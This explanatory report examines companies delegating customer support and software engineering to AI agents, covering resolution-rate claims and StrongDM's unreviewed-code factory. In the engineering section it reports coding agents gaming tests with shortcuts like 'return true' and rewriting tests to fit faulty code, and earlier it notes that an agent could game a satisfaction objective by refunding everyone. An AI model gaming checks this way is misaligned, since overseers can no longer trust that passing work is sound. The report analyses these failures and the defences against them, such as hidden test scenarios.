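# Handing whole departments to AI agents: the evidence so far and how to test readiness

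## What a department does and what it means to hand it to agents

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions with tools, such as sending emails, issuing refunds or changing code. Companies first gave agents single tasks inside a department, such as drafting a reply or fixing a bug. Some now let agents make the department's decisions as well. In February 2026, a team at StrongDM, which sells access-management and security software, published a charter under which humans neither write nor review the code, according to Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* "Our agents run customer support" can mean very different things, so it helps to specify what a company has handed over before judging whether the handover works.

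The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) gives both OpenAI's definition (systems that accomplish tasks independently for a user) and Anthropic's (systems in which a language model directs its own process and use of tools). OpenAI's *A business leader’s guide to working with agents* lists a model, tools, and guardrails (limits that humans set) as the parts of an agent. For a department, the tools matter most, because they determine whether a model can only give out information, such as the returns policy, or can also spend the company's money through the payment system.

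### The work behind the tickets

A function is the ongoing work a department is responsible for, including exceptions, policy changes and the results, so it is more than a list of tasks.

Suppose a shop sells a $120 kettle and accepts returns for 30 days. On day 37, a customer asks for a refund. She says the kettle leaks and that she missed the deadline because she was in hospital. The support desk could easily close the ticket by citing the policy and refusing, but a good one does a fair amount more than that.

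Part of a department's work is granting exceptions. Somebody has to decide whether a deadline should bind a customer who was in hospital, and the written policy won't settle it. Suchman (1983), who studied how an office audited the bills it had to pay, argued that carrying out a procedure includes working out what it means in an actual case.

The desk's staff also spot recurring problems. If ten customers write in the same month about a kettle that leaks boiling water, the shop has a faulty product, and refunds won't fix the fault. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA's) *DISP 1.3 Complaints handling rules* require financial firms to find and fix recurring problems. Under the rules, firms should also consider customers who lost out but never complained. Complaint counts can miss a pattern, so the FCA's *Complaints and root cause analysis* suggests that smaller firms also listen to a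 sample of calls or ask customer-facing staff what they have seen lately. A desk run by agents has no such staff to ask, but the software can read every incoming message, which no single employee does. Agents could well be better at spotting recurring problems, provided that someone has given them the job of looking and the authority to act on what they find.

Someone also has to decide policy, such as whether 30 days is too short for kettles. O*NET OnLine, a US database of occupations, lists 13 tasks for customer service representatives, including examining the possible causes of complaints and recommending improvements to products, packaging and billing. Representatives only recommend these changes, and they refer unresolved grievances to other departments. Of those surveyed, 30% reported "limited freedom" to make decisions. A supervisor or a head of support therefore probably makes many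 of the desk's decisions, so a company that replaces every representative with an agent may have handed over rather little of the function.

Someone also has to answer for mistakes. The FCA's rules require each firm to appoint an individual to oversee its compliance with them. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) treat delegation as assigning authority, responsibility and accountability for the outcome, as well as dividing up work. An agent can take over the authority, but nobody can sue it or dock its pay, so accountability stays with the company and its people.

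### Who may decide

A handover, then, mostly transfers authority, and economists call a unit of that authority a decision right. *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure* (Jensen and Meckling, 1992) defines it as "the right to decide on and to take an action". Inside a company, holding a decision right means being allowed to settle a given kind of question without asking anyone. The right to refund up to $50 is a small one, and the right to change the 30-day rule is larger.

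An organisation that hands out such rights has to choose who should hold each one, and then make sure that the holder uses it for the organisation's ends. For Jensen and Meckling, the choice depends largely on how much it costs to pass knowledge from one person to another. A company can bring the knowledge to whoever decides if that costs little, but may do better to move the decision to whoever has the knowledge if it costs a lot. Passing on particular facts, such as the quirk of one machine, costs more than it seems to in hindsight, because nobody knows beforehand which fact will matter and the company would have to pass on all of them.

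Briefing an agent is hard partly because experienced staff rely on undocumented knowledge. A support lead, for example, may know that one courier marks parcels as delivered a day early, but not think to write it down until a refund depends on it.

Written permissions can be misleading too. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) describes a company that sets up an agent to pre-approve discounts according to the official list of roles, while staff in practice rely on someone with no formal authority. The agent would follow the written policy and could not detect that the company works differently. The example is invented, but many people who have worked in a large organisation will recognise it.

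### Four degrees of delegation

Scales for handing control to machines are decades old. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role, from an operator who directs everything to an observer who can only watch and press an emergency stop. That scale describes a user and an agent, but for a department it is more useful to ask who handles which part of a decision.

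*Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) breaks decisions into four steps: proposing an action, ratifying it, carrying it out, and monitoring the result. Dividing these steps between agents and humans gives four degrees of delegation.

| Degree | Proposes | Ratifies | Carries out | Monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting: the agent drafts and a human decides | Agent | Human | Human | Human |
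| Approval: the agent decides and a human approves | Agent | Human | Agent | Human |
| Sampling: the agent decides within limits and humans check samples | Agent | Agent, within limits | Agent, within limits | Human, on a sample |
| Full delegation | Agent | Agent | Agent | Human, on overall results at most |

Under drafting, the agent looks up the kettle order, reads the policy and writes a suggested reply. A support worker reads the customer's message, decides for himself what to do, and sends the reply and the money himself.

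Under approval, the agent decides on a refund and prepares the payment, then waits. The support worker sees "refund $120, seven days late, hospital" and clicks to approve or reject it. OpenAI's developer documentation, *Guardrails and human review*, gives the example of a tool that cancels orders. The run pauses after the model decides to cancel an order, and a person approves or rejects the cancellation.

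Even when a human formally makes the decisions, the agent may make them in practice. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, warns that sending every action to a reviewer produces rubber-stamp approvals, and Feng and colleagues raise the same concern about disengaged users. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) explains this using the economists Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal authority, held by whoever signs off, and real authority, held by whoever controls the information and the initiative. A system that picks the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers still sign off. For example, a reviewer who approves 400 refunds a day without opening an order history has in effect fully delegated those decisions.

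Under sampling, the company sets limits, say refunds up to $150 and up to 14 days past the deadline, and the agent settles every case within them. The kettle refund is within these limits, so the customer has her money within a minute, and a human might read the case next week. If the kettle had cost $400, the agent would have escalated the case, meaning passed it to a person. According to BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows*, OpenAI's advice to developers gives large refunds as an example of when to escalate. Tomašev and colleagues sensibly suggest setting the tightest limits on the actions that are hardest to undo. For example, sending an email needs tighter limits than drafting one, because a draft can still be deleted.

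A company can estimate how often the agent gets individual cases wrong by reading a sample of its decisions, but sampling is a poor way to find out that a product is faulty. If human reviewers read a random 2% of decisions and ten customers report the leak, the chance that the reviewers see even one of those cases is about 18%. The chance that they see at least two, the fewest that could look like a pattern, is under 2%.

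Full delegation means that agents have the authority to make the department's decisions and no human reviews individual decisions before they take effect, though humans might look at the monthly totals. The agent refunds the $120 kettle and would settle the $400 one too. Agents also decide whether a hospital stay should extend the deadline for everybody, whether 30 days is the right deadline, and whether the shop's support desk should have the kettle pulled from sale.

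Fama and Jensen give a reason to be wary of full delegation. They argue that organisations whose decision-makers don't bear much of the financial consequences survive partly because they keep proposing and carrying out decisions separate from ratifying and monitoring them. An agent bears no financial consequences, and full delegation lets it ratify its own proposals. The concern still partly applies to agents, even though the theory is about self-interested people and an agent has no use for money. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a system can also go wrong by scoring well on an imperfect objective that its designers gave it. For example, an agent that the company rates on customer satisfaction might refund everyone.

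### Four claims that sound alike

A company that reports success with agents could be claiming any of four things, and evidence for one may be weak evidence for the others.

The most modest claim is that agents can do the tasks. To support it, a company would need to test them on a representative set of cases, including hard ones. It would have to run each case several times, because an agent that succeeds once may fail on the next attempt. It would also have to check that the agent broke no company rules. Even an excellent result would not show how much the company has delegated. Feng and colleagues observe that developers can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a less capable one run alone on simple work. To connect capability with autonomy, they propose running the tasks with no human help, then adding help step by step until the agent reaches a set pass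 mark. This would show the least human involvement the agent needs to reach that mark.

A different claim is that agents handle most of the volume. The evidence for this claim is a count of customer contacts, with a stated definition of "solved" and some check on whether the customer had to come back. The definition matters because companies define their resolution rates differently. Even if agents close 8,000 of 10,000 contacts in a month, the other 2,000 may include every exception, every safety complaint and every letter from a lawyer.

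The volume of work agents handle doesn't show that they make the decisions. An agent could talk to every customer and still send every refund decision to a human. Showing that agents decide requires a list of who has the right to make each of the department's decisions, the permissions set in the software, and a record of how often humans overrule the agents. That record needs careful reading, because a 99% approval rate could come from an inattentive reviewer just as easily as from an excellent agent.

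The hardest claim to support is that the function keeps working when conditions change. A company considering full delegation needs this claim more than the others, and a few good months do very little to support it. The evidence has to cover a period long enough for something to go differently, such as a new product, a courier strike or a new kind of fraud. It also needs a comparison, ideally with a similar desk that humans run through the same events. In their paper on *MiniCorp*, a simulated online retailer staffed by agents, Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction between completing assigned tasks and keeping an organisation going. They note that the consequences of business decisions may take months or years to show. Rehearsals can shorten the wait somewhat, by letting agents decide live cases without carrying the decisions out, or by switching the agents off to see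 whether humans can still run the desk.

### The kinds of evidence

Eight kinds of evidence bear on these claims, and each has a characteristic weakness.

- Company reports describe real departments at full scale, but the company chooses what to count and has every reason to look good.
- Employer surveys cover many firms at once, though they record what managers believe about their firms, which may not be what happened.
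- A randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the AI, is the best way to show that the AI caused a difference, but its result may not carry over to other firms or to a fuller handover.
- Live experiments put agents in charge of real businesses with real customers and money, and one shop can't show what is typical.
- Simulations let researchers replay the same moment with a different decision, at the risk of what Zeng and colleagues call simulator overfitting, where agents learn quirks of the simulator that don't hold in real markets.
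- Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, allow direct comparisons between agents, but they measure narrow skills and, as Lassiter and Bent note, agents often exploit shortcuts to score well.
- Incident reports can show in detail how a deployment failed, without telling anyone how many other failures went unreported or how many deployments went fine.
- Research on lost human understanding examines whether people can still run or repair what they have stopped doing themselves, and its main difficulty is time, because skills may fade over years and full delegation is too new for anyone to have watched that happen.

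## Customer support as companies report it

Customer support suits AI agents better than most other departments because many customers ask the same few questions. The software also logs every conversation, so a company can easily publish the percentage its agents handled. Six companies have given figures worth comparing: Klarna, a Swedish payments company; Salesforce and ServiceNow, which both sell business software; the Commonwealth Bank of Australia; Ingka Group, the largest Ikea retailer; and Dukaan, an Indian e-commerce platform.

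Their headline percentages range from 47% to 90%, and much of that spread may come from differences in what the companies count. Salesforce and ServiceNow sell the agents whose results they report, so they have an extra reason to choose a flattering count.

### Building a resolution rate

A resolution rate is the share of customer contacts that a company counts as solved without a human. The company decides what "solved" means and which contacts to include in the total.

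Suppose 1,000 customers contact a shop's support agent in a month. The agent passes 150 of them to staff, and 200 give up partway through. Another 100 get an answer but come back later with the same problem because the answer didn't work. The agent solves the other 550 customers' problems.

| What the shop counts as resolved | Contacts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every contact that the agent didn't pass to staff | 850 | 85% |
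| The same, minus customers who gave up | 650 | 65% |
| Only problems that stayed solved | 550 | 55% |

The 85% is the easiest rate to calculate because the software records every case it passes to staff. The 55% is harder because somebody has to find out why 200 people left. Some of them may have been satisfied with the answer and closed the window without saying so. If half of them did, the agent solved 650 problems, and the shop could fairly object that 55% is too low. To support that objection, it would need to contact a sample of the people who left.

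Returning customers can even raise the rate. If the software logs each of the 100 returns as a new contact, and the agent again passes none of them to staff, the shop has 1,100 contacts, of which 950 never reached a person. Its rate rises from 85% to 86% because of answers that failed. The shop can avoid this by linking contacts from the same customer and waiting a week or a month before it counts a problem as solved. It will still count a problem as solved when the customer believes a wrong answer, such as a company policy the bot invented.

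The total used to calculate the percentage matters just as much. If the shop also takes 500 phone calls a month, all answered by staff, the agent's 550 solved problems are only 37% of the department's 1,500 contacts. Both percentages are correct, but only the lower one covers the whole department.

### One help site, four rates

Salesforce put Agentforce, the agent product it sells, on its own help site in early 2025 and has since published several resolution rates. On an undated page, it reported 76%, when Agentforce had handled more than 1.7 million conversations. Engage Evolution's *Agentforce’s 2.6M Support Chats at 63% Resolution Set the Benchmark* (2026), a marketing blog's summary of a Salesforce newsroom post, says that in April 2026 the company reported resolving 63% of 2.6 million conversations. Salesforce reported 70% when the total had reached 4.3 million inquiries. The company's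 UK chief executive claimed 85% "resolution without human intervention", according to ITPro's *Marc Benioff’s agentic AI gambit is paying dividends*.

The 85% is hard to interpret without a count of conversations. The other three rates come with running totals, which allow a rough check. If each rate covered every conversation since launch, the totals would imply the following.

| Conversations to date | Rate | Resolved to date | Share resolved since the previous row |
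|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 million | 76% | 1.29 million | |
| 2.6 million | 63% | 1.64 million | 38% |
| 4.3 million | 70% | 3.01 million | 81% |

It seems more likely that Salesforce changed what it counted, or that the 76% covered only recent weeks, because it would be very odd for an agent to get that much worse and then that much better. The rates therefore can't show whether Agentforce improved.

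To its credit, Salesforce used a stricter measure for its 76% than it had to. It reports on the same page that Agentforce escalated only 5% of inquiries to a human support engineer, so it could have claimed 95% by counting every conversation that didn't reach a person. That leaves 19% of inquiries that Agentforce neither resolved nor escalated, which would be about 320,000 of the 1.7 million conversations. Some of those customers presumably gave up, and others may have found what they needed without confirming it.

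The 76% is still a share of Agentforce's own conversations. Salesforce says its staff also dealt with 1.3 million more complex cases. If the two counts cover the same period and don't overlap much, Agentforce resolved about 43% of the combined total. Even the 43% may overstate how much work Agentforce took from staff. Salesforce describes it as a new channel on a site with over 60 million visits a year, and some people who now ask the agent would once have searched the site and never contacted support.

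Salesforce now sells a version called Help Agent and charges buyers only when the agent resolves an issue "autonomously, start to finish". This rule appears to exclude customers who ask for a human or walk away, so it is closer to the shop's 65% than to its 85%. It also gives buyers a reason to dispute the definition, which is probably better than leaving it to the seller's marketing department. Buyers would still want to know who pays when a customer returns the next day with the same problem. CXM's *Salesforce Unveils Help Agent With Outcome-Based Pricing* cautions that the 70% is Salesforce's own figure.

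Salesforce has also reportedly cut about 4,000 support jobs. We can't tell from these rates how many of those jobs the agents replaced, because a password question and a two-day technical investigation each count as one contact.

### Supporting a request and resolving it

ServiceNow makes the highest claim of the six, at 90%. *ServiceNow Claims AI Handles 90% of Its Customer Service Queries* (Mitchell, 2026) takes the figure from an interview with the company's chief executive, Bill McDermott, who applied it to customer service, IT service and HR service together.

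ServiceNow's own accounts of its customer support are more modest. The company says AI agents "support" 89% of customer self-service requests, a figure it elsewhere calls an estimate. Supporting a request might mean solving it or just finding the customer a relevant article. Self-service requests also come from customers trying to manage without staff, so the figure doesn't cover the whole department.

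For cases that do go through the support desk, ServiceNow gives a much lower figure. It says agents automate 37% of the workflow, through tasks such as routing, categorising and summarising. An agent that sorts and summarises a case saves the support engineer some time, but the engineer still has to solve the problem.

The 90% figure better fits ServiceNow's internal IT desk, where the company says agents handle 90% of employees' IT support requests with "96% resolution efficiency". If that means agents resolve 96% of the requests they handle, they resolve about 86% of all requests, which is impressive for a company with more than 29,000 employees. But an IT desk supports colleagues using equipment and software the company chose, while a customer support desk has to deal with whatever changes customers have made to the product.

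In July 2025, ServiceNow reported that its support employees used agents to resolve 80% of complex cases involving the administration and maintenance of customers' systems, and that customers got solutions to such cases 50% faster. This is useful evidence about difficult cases, but employees were still involved, so the arrangement sounds closer to drafting or approval than to full delegation.

In defence of its figures, ServiceNow says it laid nobody off and moved 85% of its human IT support staff to other work, while the remaining 15% manage agents, take the most complex cases and look after important users. ServiceNow's head of people, Jacqui Canney, describes the result as reallocated capacity in CX Today's *ServiceNow Ran Agentic AI on Itself*. Moving most of a team to other jobs is better evidence than a percentage, because a company would soon notice the loss if the agents weren't doing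 the work. ServiceNow was also growing from 14,000 to nearly 30,000 employees, which must have made it much easier to find other work for those people.

### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank change course

Klarna is probably the best-known case. One month after launching an assistant powered by OpenAI's technology, Klarna (2024) announced that the assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna said that customers were as satisfied as with human staff and finished in under 2 minutes, compared with 11 before. It also said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time staff, and expected it to improve profit by $40 million that year. According to OpenAI, the assistant could manage refunds and returns as well as answer questions.

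The two-thirds figure is a share of chats and doesn't show how many problems the assistant solved. Klarna published one figure that bears on this, a 25% drop in repeat inquiries. That is a better sign of solved problems than a low escalation rate, although customers who give up also stop sending repeat inquiries.

Klarna's figure of 700 workers is an estimate of labour, not a count of people who left. Dividing 2.3 million conversations by 700 gives about 3,300 per worker per month. At 160 working hours a month, each conversation would take a worker just under 3 minutes, although customers had previously needed 11 minutes. Both times can be right if staff used to handle several chats at once. Klarna could have claimed more than 2,600 workers by assuming one chat at a time, so the 700 isn't obviously inflated, but it depends heavily on how many chats a worker is assumed to handle at once.

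In May 2025, Klarna started recruiting people for customer service again. According to Fortune (2025), its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had focused too much on cost and that the result was "lower quality". A spokesperson told Fortune that Klarna was "very much still AI-first" and was still not replacing employees who left, apart from hiring freelance customer service workers.

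Klarna had never stopped relying on people. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that the company was still outsourcing work to "the few thousand human agents" in 2025. The assistant took two-thirds of chats. If the other third had been similar, about 350 full-time workers could have handled them. Phone calls, emails and part-time workers may explain some of the gap between 350 and a few thousand, but the rest suggests that the chats left for people took much longer. Siemiatkowski has said that Klarna could make the switch because so many customers were asking simple questions, such as whether they had paid.

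Klarna has since settled on two tiers of service. On a podcast that CX Dive summarised in 2026, Siemiatkowski said that Klarna's assistant answers the easy questions and people provide a "VIP experience". Klarna recruits some of these people from among its own customers, who log in and work when they like, much as Uber drivers do. Siemiatkowski says that satisfaction with them is "through the roof". The podcast's host was less sure, and said that companies often leave support staff poorly prepared to provide that kind of service, according to CX Foundation (2026).

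Klarna kept using its assistant after the change of course. Six months later, in November 2025, Siemiatkowski said it was doing the work of more than 850 full-time employees and had saved $60 million, according to Observer's *Klarna’s First Public Earnings Report* (2025). He also says nobody lost a job when Klarna introduced the assistant, because the company bought less work from outsourcing firms, whose employees moved to other clients.

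Klarna also cites its company-wide results, reporting that revenue grew by 104% between late 2022 and late 2025 while operating expenses fell by 8% and headcount by 49%. This is decent evidence that the company became leaner, but weak evidence about support. If the support workers worked for outsourcing firms, they were never part of Klarna's headcount, so replacing them can't explain the drop.

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed a much smaller cut. In July 2025, it told the Finance Sector Union that it would remove 90 roles, 45 of them because of a new voice bot on its customer inquiries line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. Those 45 jobs were about 2% of the bank's contact centre staff, which Information Age puts at 2,400.

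The bank claimed the voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*, but staff said calls were rising. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* describes managers offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, and in August the bank gave in. It apologised and let the 45 employees choose between staying, moving elsewhere in the bank and leaving with a payment.

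The bank told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, managers admitted that they hadn't properly considered that a rise in calls would last for months. The union had a stake in the dispute, but its explanation is plausible, and it could be true even if the voice bot worked well. If customers made 3,000 more calls a week and the bot took 2,000 of them, the bank's claim would be true and staff would still have 1,000 more calls to answer. The bank needed to know how many calls would arrive over the coming months, and it couldn't work that out from the number the bot had taken.

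Nine months later, the bank was reporting far more automation. In May 2026, about 84.6% of its self-service messaging interactions were "resolved end-to-end in the messaging channel", according to one of its managers in iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*. The bank uses an agent that reads each request and routes it to another AI system or to a person, so that sensitive conversations can go to a specialist. The percentage covers only messages that began as self-service, so it leaves out calls to the phone line where the 45 people worked. Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts* gives the figure as "almost nine in every 10 customer conversations", which is higher and covers a much wider group of customers.

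The same article cites a Bloomberg report from July 2026 that hundreds of people at Nutun, a contractor based in Johannesburg, had lost their jobs on the bank's online chat service. The bank's chief executive, Matt Comyn, had written in May that smaller teams would do some of its work, according to The Straits Times' *Top Australia bank CEO says AI will mean smaller teams*. The bank restored 45 jobs in Australia but apparently went on to replace many more people abroad. At both Klarna and Commonwealth Bank, much of the change seems to have been among contractors, so neither company's own headcount is a good measure of how agents affected its support desk.

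### Retraining at Ikea and dismissals at Dukaan

Ingka, the Ikea retailer, has kept its support workers and given them different work. Ingka Group's *AI and Remote Selling bring IKEA design expertise to the many* (2023) reports that its chatbot, Billie, resolved about 47% of the enquiries it received between 2021 and 2023, or 3.2 million interactions, which saved nearly €13 million. Ingka also says that it retrained 8,500 call centre workers for jobs such as selling furniture and designing rooms remotely.

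Other outlets have repeated Billie's 47% figure with different meanings. RTÉ describes it as a share of customers' queries to call centres, which would include queries from people who never used Billie. *IKEA Retrains 8,500 Call Center Staff* (Cole, 2026) describes it as a share of the customers who used the tool. Ingka's wording implies that Billie received about 6.8 million enquiries and failed to resolve 3.6 million of them. Cole adds that the rate is now 74%, citing Fortune.

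Ingka's figures don't quite support the common claim that Ikea used AI to free thousands of workers for better jobs. Its chatbot, Billie, handled 3.2 million interactions over roughly two years, or about four a week for each of the 8,500 workers who were retrained. If a call centre worker handles 40 contacts a day, Billie did the work of around 180 people. The retraining may well have been a good idea, but it looks more like a sales strategy than a result of the time Billie saved.

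It is hard to tell whether the strategy worked. Ingka reported remote sales of €1.3 billion for the year to August 2022, or 3.3% of its total, and hoped to reach 10% in the next few years. Cole reports €1.25 billion for the latest financial year, up from €1.08 billion. If Ingka's and Cole's figures measure the same thing, remote sales fell after 2022 and have since recovered to slightly below their 2022 level.

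In July 2023, Dukaan's founder, Suumit Shah, announced that he had laid off 90% of his support team because of a chatbot (Fortune, 2023). He wrote that the time to a first response had dropped from 1 minute 44 seconds to zero, the time to a resolution from over 2 hours to just over 3 minutes, and support costs by about 85%. The chatbot, called Lina, answered general questions and questions about a customer's own account, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims to have replaced 90 percent of its support staff*. Shah said he made the change because start-ups now had to put profit first. Fortune (2023) reported that he was still defending the decision in October, after a public backlash.

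Dukaan is the weakest of the six cases because its numbers come from a founder's post on social media and measure only speed and cost. A chatbot conversation can also end within three minutes because the answer was wrong or the customer gave up. Data on how many customers came back with the same problem, and how many closed their accounts, would help show whether they were better off.

### Hard cases, costs and decisions

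The companies make a good case that agents can handle a large share of routine contacts. Klarna, Salesforce and Ingka each report millions of conversations, over periods long enough that a complete failure would have become obvious. Even under a strict definition of "resolved", agents are very likely solving many simple problems. There is much less evidence on how well they handle difficult ones.

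Klarna and Salesforce both report that customers rate agents about as highly as staff, but the scores aren't directly comparable because staff at both companies get the harder cases. For example, if customers rate staff 9 out of 10 on easy questions and 7 on hard ones, and staff get equal numbers of each, they average 8. An agent that takes only easy questions and scores 8 would match that average, even though staff score 9 on the same kind of question. Surveys may also miss customers who gave up in frustration. A fair comparison would randomly assign similar questions to agents and staff, then check later whether the problem had been solved.

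Claims about savings have a similar gap. Klarna's $60 million, Ingka's €13 million and Dukaan's 85% are estimates of what the companies no longer spend on answering customers. A department's total cost would also include the software, its supervision, any mistaken refunds and the loss of customers who leave. Some of these costs appear later and in another department's budget. Siemiatkowski's complaint about quality suggests Klarna was paying some of them, and Commonwealth Bank had to offer overtime just as its managers thought they could do without 45 people.

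A resolution rate, like any count of volume, doesn't show who makes the decisions. Changing an order, which Salesforce says its Help Agent can do, requires the authority to make a decision, while telling a customer whether she has paid Klarna does not. The rate counts each as one resolved contact.

Agents may have more control over when to escalate. Commonwealth Bank's routing agent, for example, helps determine which customers reach a person. This decision is fairly important because customers who are wrongly kept from staff have no obvious way to appeal. It also affects the resolution rate, since on the loosest definition of "resolved" an agent can reach 100% by never escalating.

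At both companies that changed course, people noticed the problem and had the authority to fix it. Siemiatkowski concluded that quality had suffered and decided that any customer who wanted to reach a person should be able to. At Commonwealth Bank, employees answering the phones could tell that calls were rising when their managers believed they were falling, and team leaders were available to take some of the calls. A company that had handed its whole support desk to AI agents would need another way to spot the problem, and would have no team leaders to take calls.

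## Product and engineering work without human review

Software suits agents better than customer support in one way, because a company can test a program thousands of times before any customer uses it. A few teams now trust such tests enough to stop having one engineer read another's changes, a check that most software companies rely on.

Engineers usually submit their work as a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a program's code. A colleague reads it, asks for corrections and merges it into the program. Agents can write code much faster than people can read it, so review soon becomes a bottleneck. Osmani argues in *Software Factories, Light and Dark* that writing, testing and scanning code now cost almost nothing, which leaves human review as the one expensive step.

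### From autocomplete to the dark factory

In January 2026, the entrepreneur Dan Shapiro proposed a scale, numbered zero to five, for how much programming people leave to AI. He modelled it on the levels of automation in self-driving cars. Willison (2026) summarises it in *The Five Levels*.

| Level | Shapiro's name | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Spicy autocomplete | Accepts suggestions or copies snippets from a chatbot |
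| 1 | Coding intern | Reviews all the minor pieces of code that the AI writes |
| 2 | Junior developer | Works in a pair with the AI and reads every line |
| 3 | Developer | Reviews code full-time, because the AI writes most of it |
| 4 | Engineering team | Works on specifications and plans, and manages the agents |
| 5 | Dark software factory | Supplies a specification and doesn't look at the code |

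The last name comes from factories staffed by robots, where nobody needs the lights on.

Up to level 3, a human still reads the AI's code, much as under drafting or approval. At level 5, which Shapiro describes as "a black box that turns specs into software", agents decide whether code is good enough. The company has then fully delegated its programming but not its product, because somebody has to decide what goes into the specification.

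Level 5 seems to be rare. Shapiro knew of only a handful of people working this way, in teams of fewer than five. PostHog's *Can software factories actually work?* reports that agents write about 70% of the software company's pull requests and that humans skim at least 80% of those. So at most about 14% of its pull requests are written by an agent and not looked at by a human, although a skim may not catch many problems.

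### How StrongDM's software factory works

StrongDM's AI team is probably the best-known example of level 5. Its charter bans people from writing or reviewing code. The team's three members started in July 2025, and one of them, StrongDM's chief technology officer, explains the approach in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026). He had noticed in late 2024 that a new version of Anthropic's Claude could work on long programming tasks without its errors piling up. The ban on hand-written code began as a hunch about how far this ability could go.

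Suppose the team wants software that removes an employee's access to the finance folders when she moves to the sales department. People start by writing down what the software should do. StrongDM says humans define the intent, the scenarios to handle and the constraints. They might have to decide whether the employee keeps her access for a week to hand over her work.

A coding agent called Attractor then does the job without further conversation. StrongDM's *Products* says it runs from start to finish "when the work is fully specified", which is a demanding condition. StrongDM has published Attractor as a specification of three documents, with no code. Anyone who wants the program can give the documents to their own coding agent to build it.

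The agents both write and test their code, and McCarthy says that at first they cheated with shortcuts such as "return true", an instruction that makes a piece of code answer yes every time. If a test checks only that the finance director can open the finance folders, code that lets everybody in would pass. Agents that can edit the tests can also rewrite them to match faulty code.

StrongDM's solution was to write tests that the coding agents couldn't see. Each test, which the team calls a scenario, describes how a user would complete a whole task. The team often keeps scenarios outside the code base. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison compares this to hiring an outside team to test software aggressively, which is effective but expensive.

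An AI model judges whether each attempt at a scenario went well. Much of StrongDM's software contains AI and may behave differently each time, so a single pass or fail isn't very informative. The team instead calculates a satisfaction score, the fraction of attempts across all scenarios that would probably satisfy the user.

A high score can still hide a serious fault. Suppose the agents attempt 200 scenarios five times each, and the judge approves 970 of the 1,000 attempts, a score of 97%. The 30 failures could be one failure in each of 30 scenarios, or six scenarios that fail every time. If one of those six is "remove a dismissed employee's access", no customer should accept the software. A company using such a score would need separate limits for the failures it considers unacceptable.

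StrongDM's software controls access to other companies' services, which charge for heavy use and limit the number of requests. Some failures would also be dangerous to cause on a live service. The team therefore had agents build working copies of Okta, Jira, Slack, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets to run its scenarios on. McCarthy says the team can run thousands of scenarios an hour on these copies.

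As Willison understood it, the agents built each copy from the service's public documentation. Jay Taylor, who created the copies, then checked them against the popular software libraries that programmers use to connect to the real services, aiming for full compatibility. Willison's account includes a picture of simulated new employees introducing themselves in the imitation Slack.

Agents keep revising the code in response to the results, and no human reviews it. According to StrongDM's *Factory*, people focus on stating what they want and correcting the system as a whole. If the software kept mishandling contractors, for example, they might add a scenario about contractors and let the agents fix the code.

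All this testing is expensive. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models has room for improvement. Willison puts that at $20,000 a month per engineer and says the method would interest him far less at that price. Osmani's "almost nothing" also looks optimistic for a team that tests on this scale.

There is little evidence that the factory produces good software. Willison visited the team in October 2025 and saw working demonstrations of the coding agent, the copied services and the simulated testers. These were impressive after three months, but they were demonstrations for an invited guest. McCarthy publishes no satisfaction scores and no count of the faults that reached customers, so his account is much more useful as a description of a method than as proof that it works.

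By 16 January 2026, three weeks before McCarthy publicly described the factory, Delinea, another access-management company, had agreed to buy StrongDM (TechIntelPro, 2026, *Delinea Acquires StrongDM to Redefine Identity Security*). The purchase had closed by 5 March (Ordman, 2026, *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization*). The AI team was only six months old when the companies agreed to the deal, so Delinea was probably paying mostly for StrongDM's existing business, and the sale is weak evidence for or against the factory.

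### Objections to unread code

The most important objection in Stanford Law School's analysis is that StrongDM uses AI to judge AI. Hiding the scenarios stops an agent from tailoring its code to them, but it doesn't help if the agent and the judge misunderstand the task in the same way. For example, both might take "when an employee leaves" to mean her last day, but the customer wants to cut off access as soon as she is dismissed.

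How much this matters depends on how often the agent and the judge make the same mistakes. Suppose the coding agent gets 5% of cases wrong. A judge that misses one error in ten lets faults through in 0.5% of cases. If the judge shares so many of the agent's misunderstandings that it misses six in ten, faults get through in 3% of cases. The satisfaction score would be higher with the worse judge, because that judge would approve more of the faulty attempts.

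StrongDM can partly answer this objection, because the people who define the scenarios bring an understanding of the task that the agents may lack. But McCarthy's post also shows a tool for curating "synthetic" scenarios, so AI apparently drafts some of them. Taylor's use of existing software libraries is a better safeguard, because other programmers wrote those libraries for the real services. If the imitation Slack doesn't work with them, it is wrong, even if the agents judge it correct. However, the libraries check only the imitation services, and StrongDM has no equivalent check for its own product.

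Human review can also miss faults. Colleagues can share a misunderstanding, and a tired reviewer may approve a long pull request after reading only part of it. To compare the two methods fairly, a company would have to build similar software with and without human review and count the faults users find over the following year.

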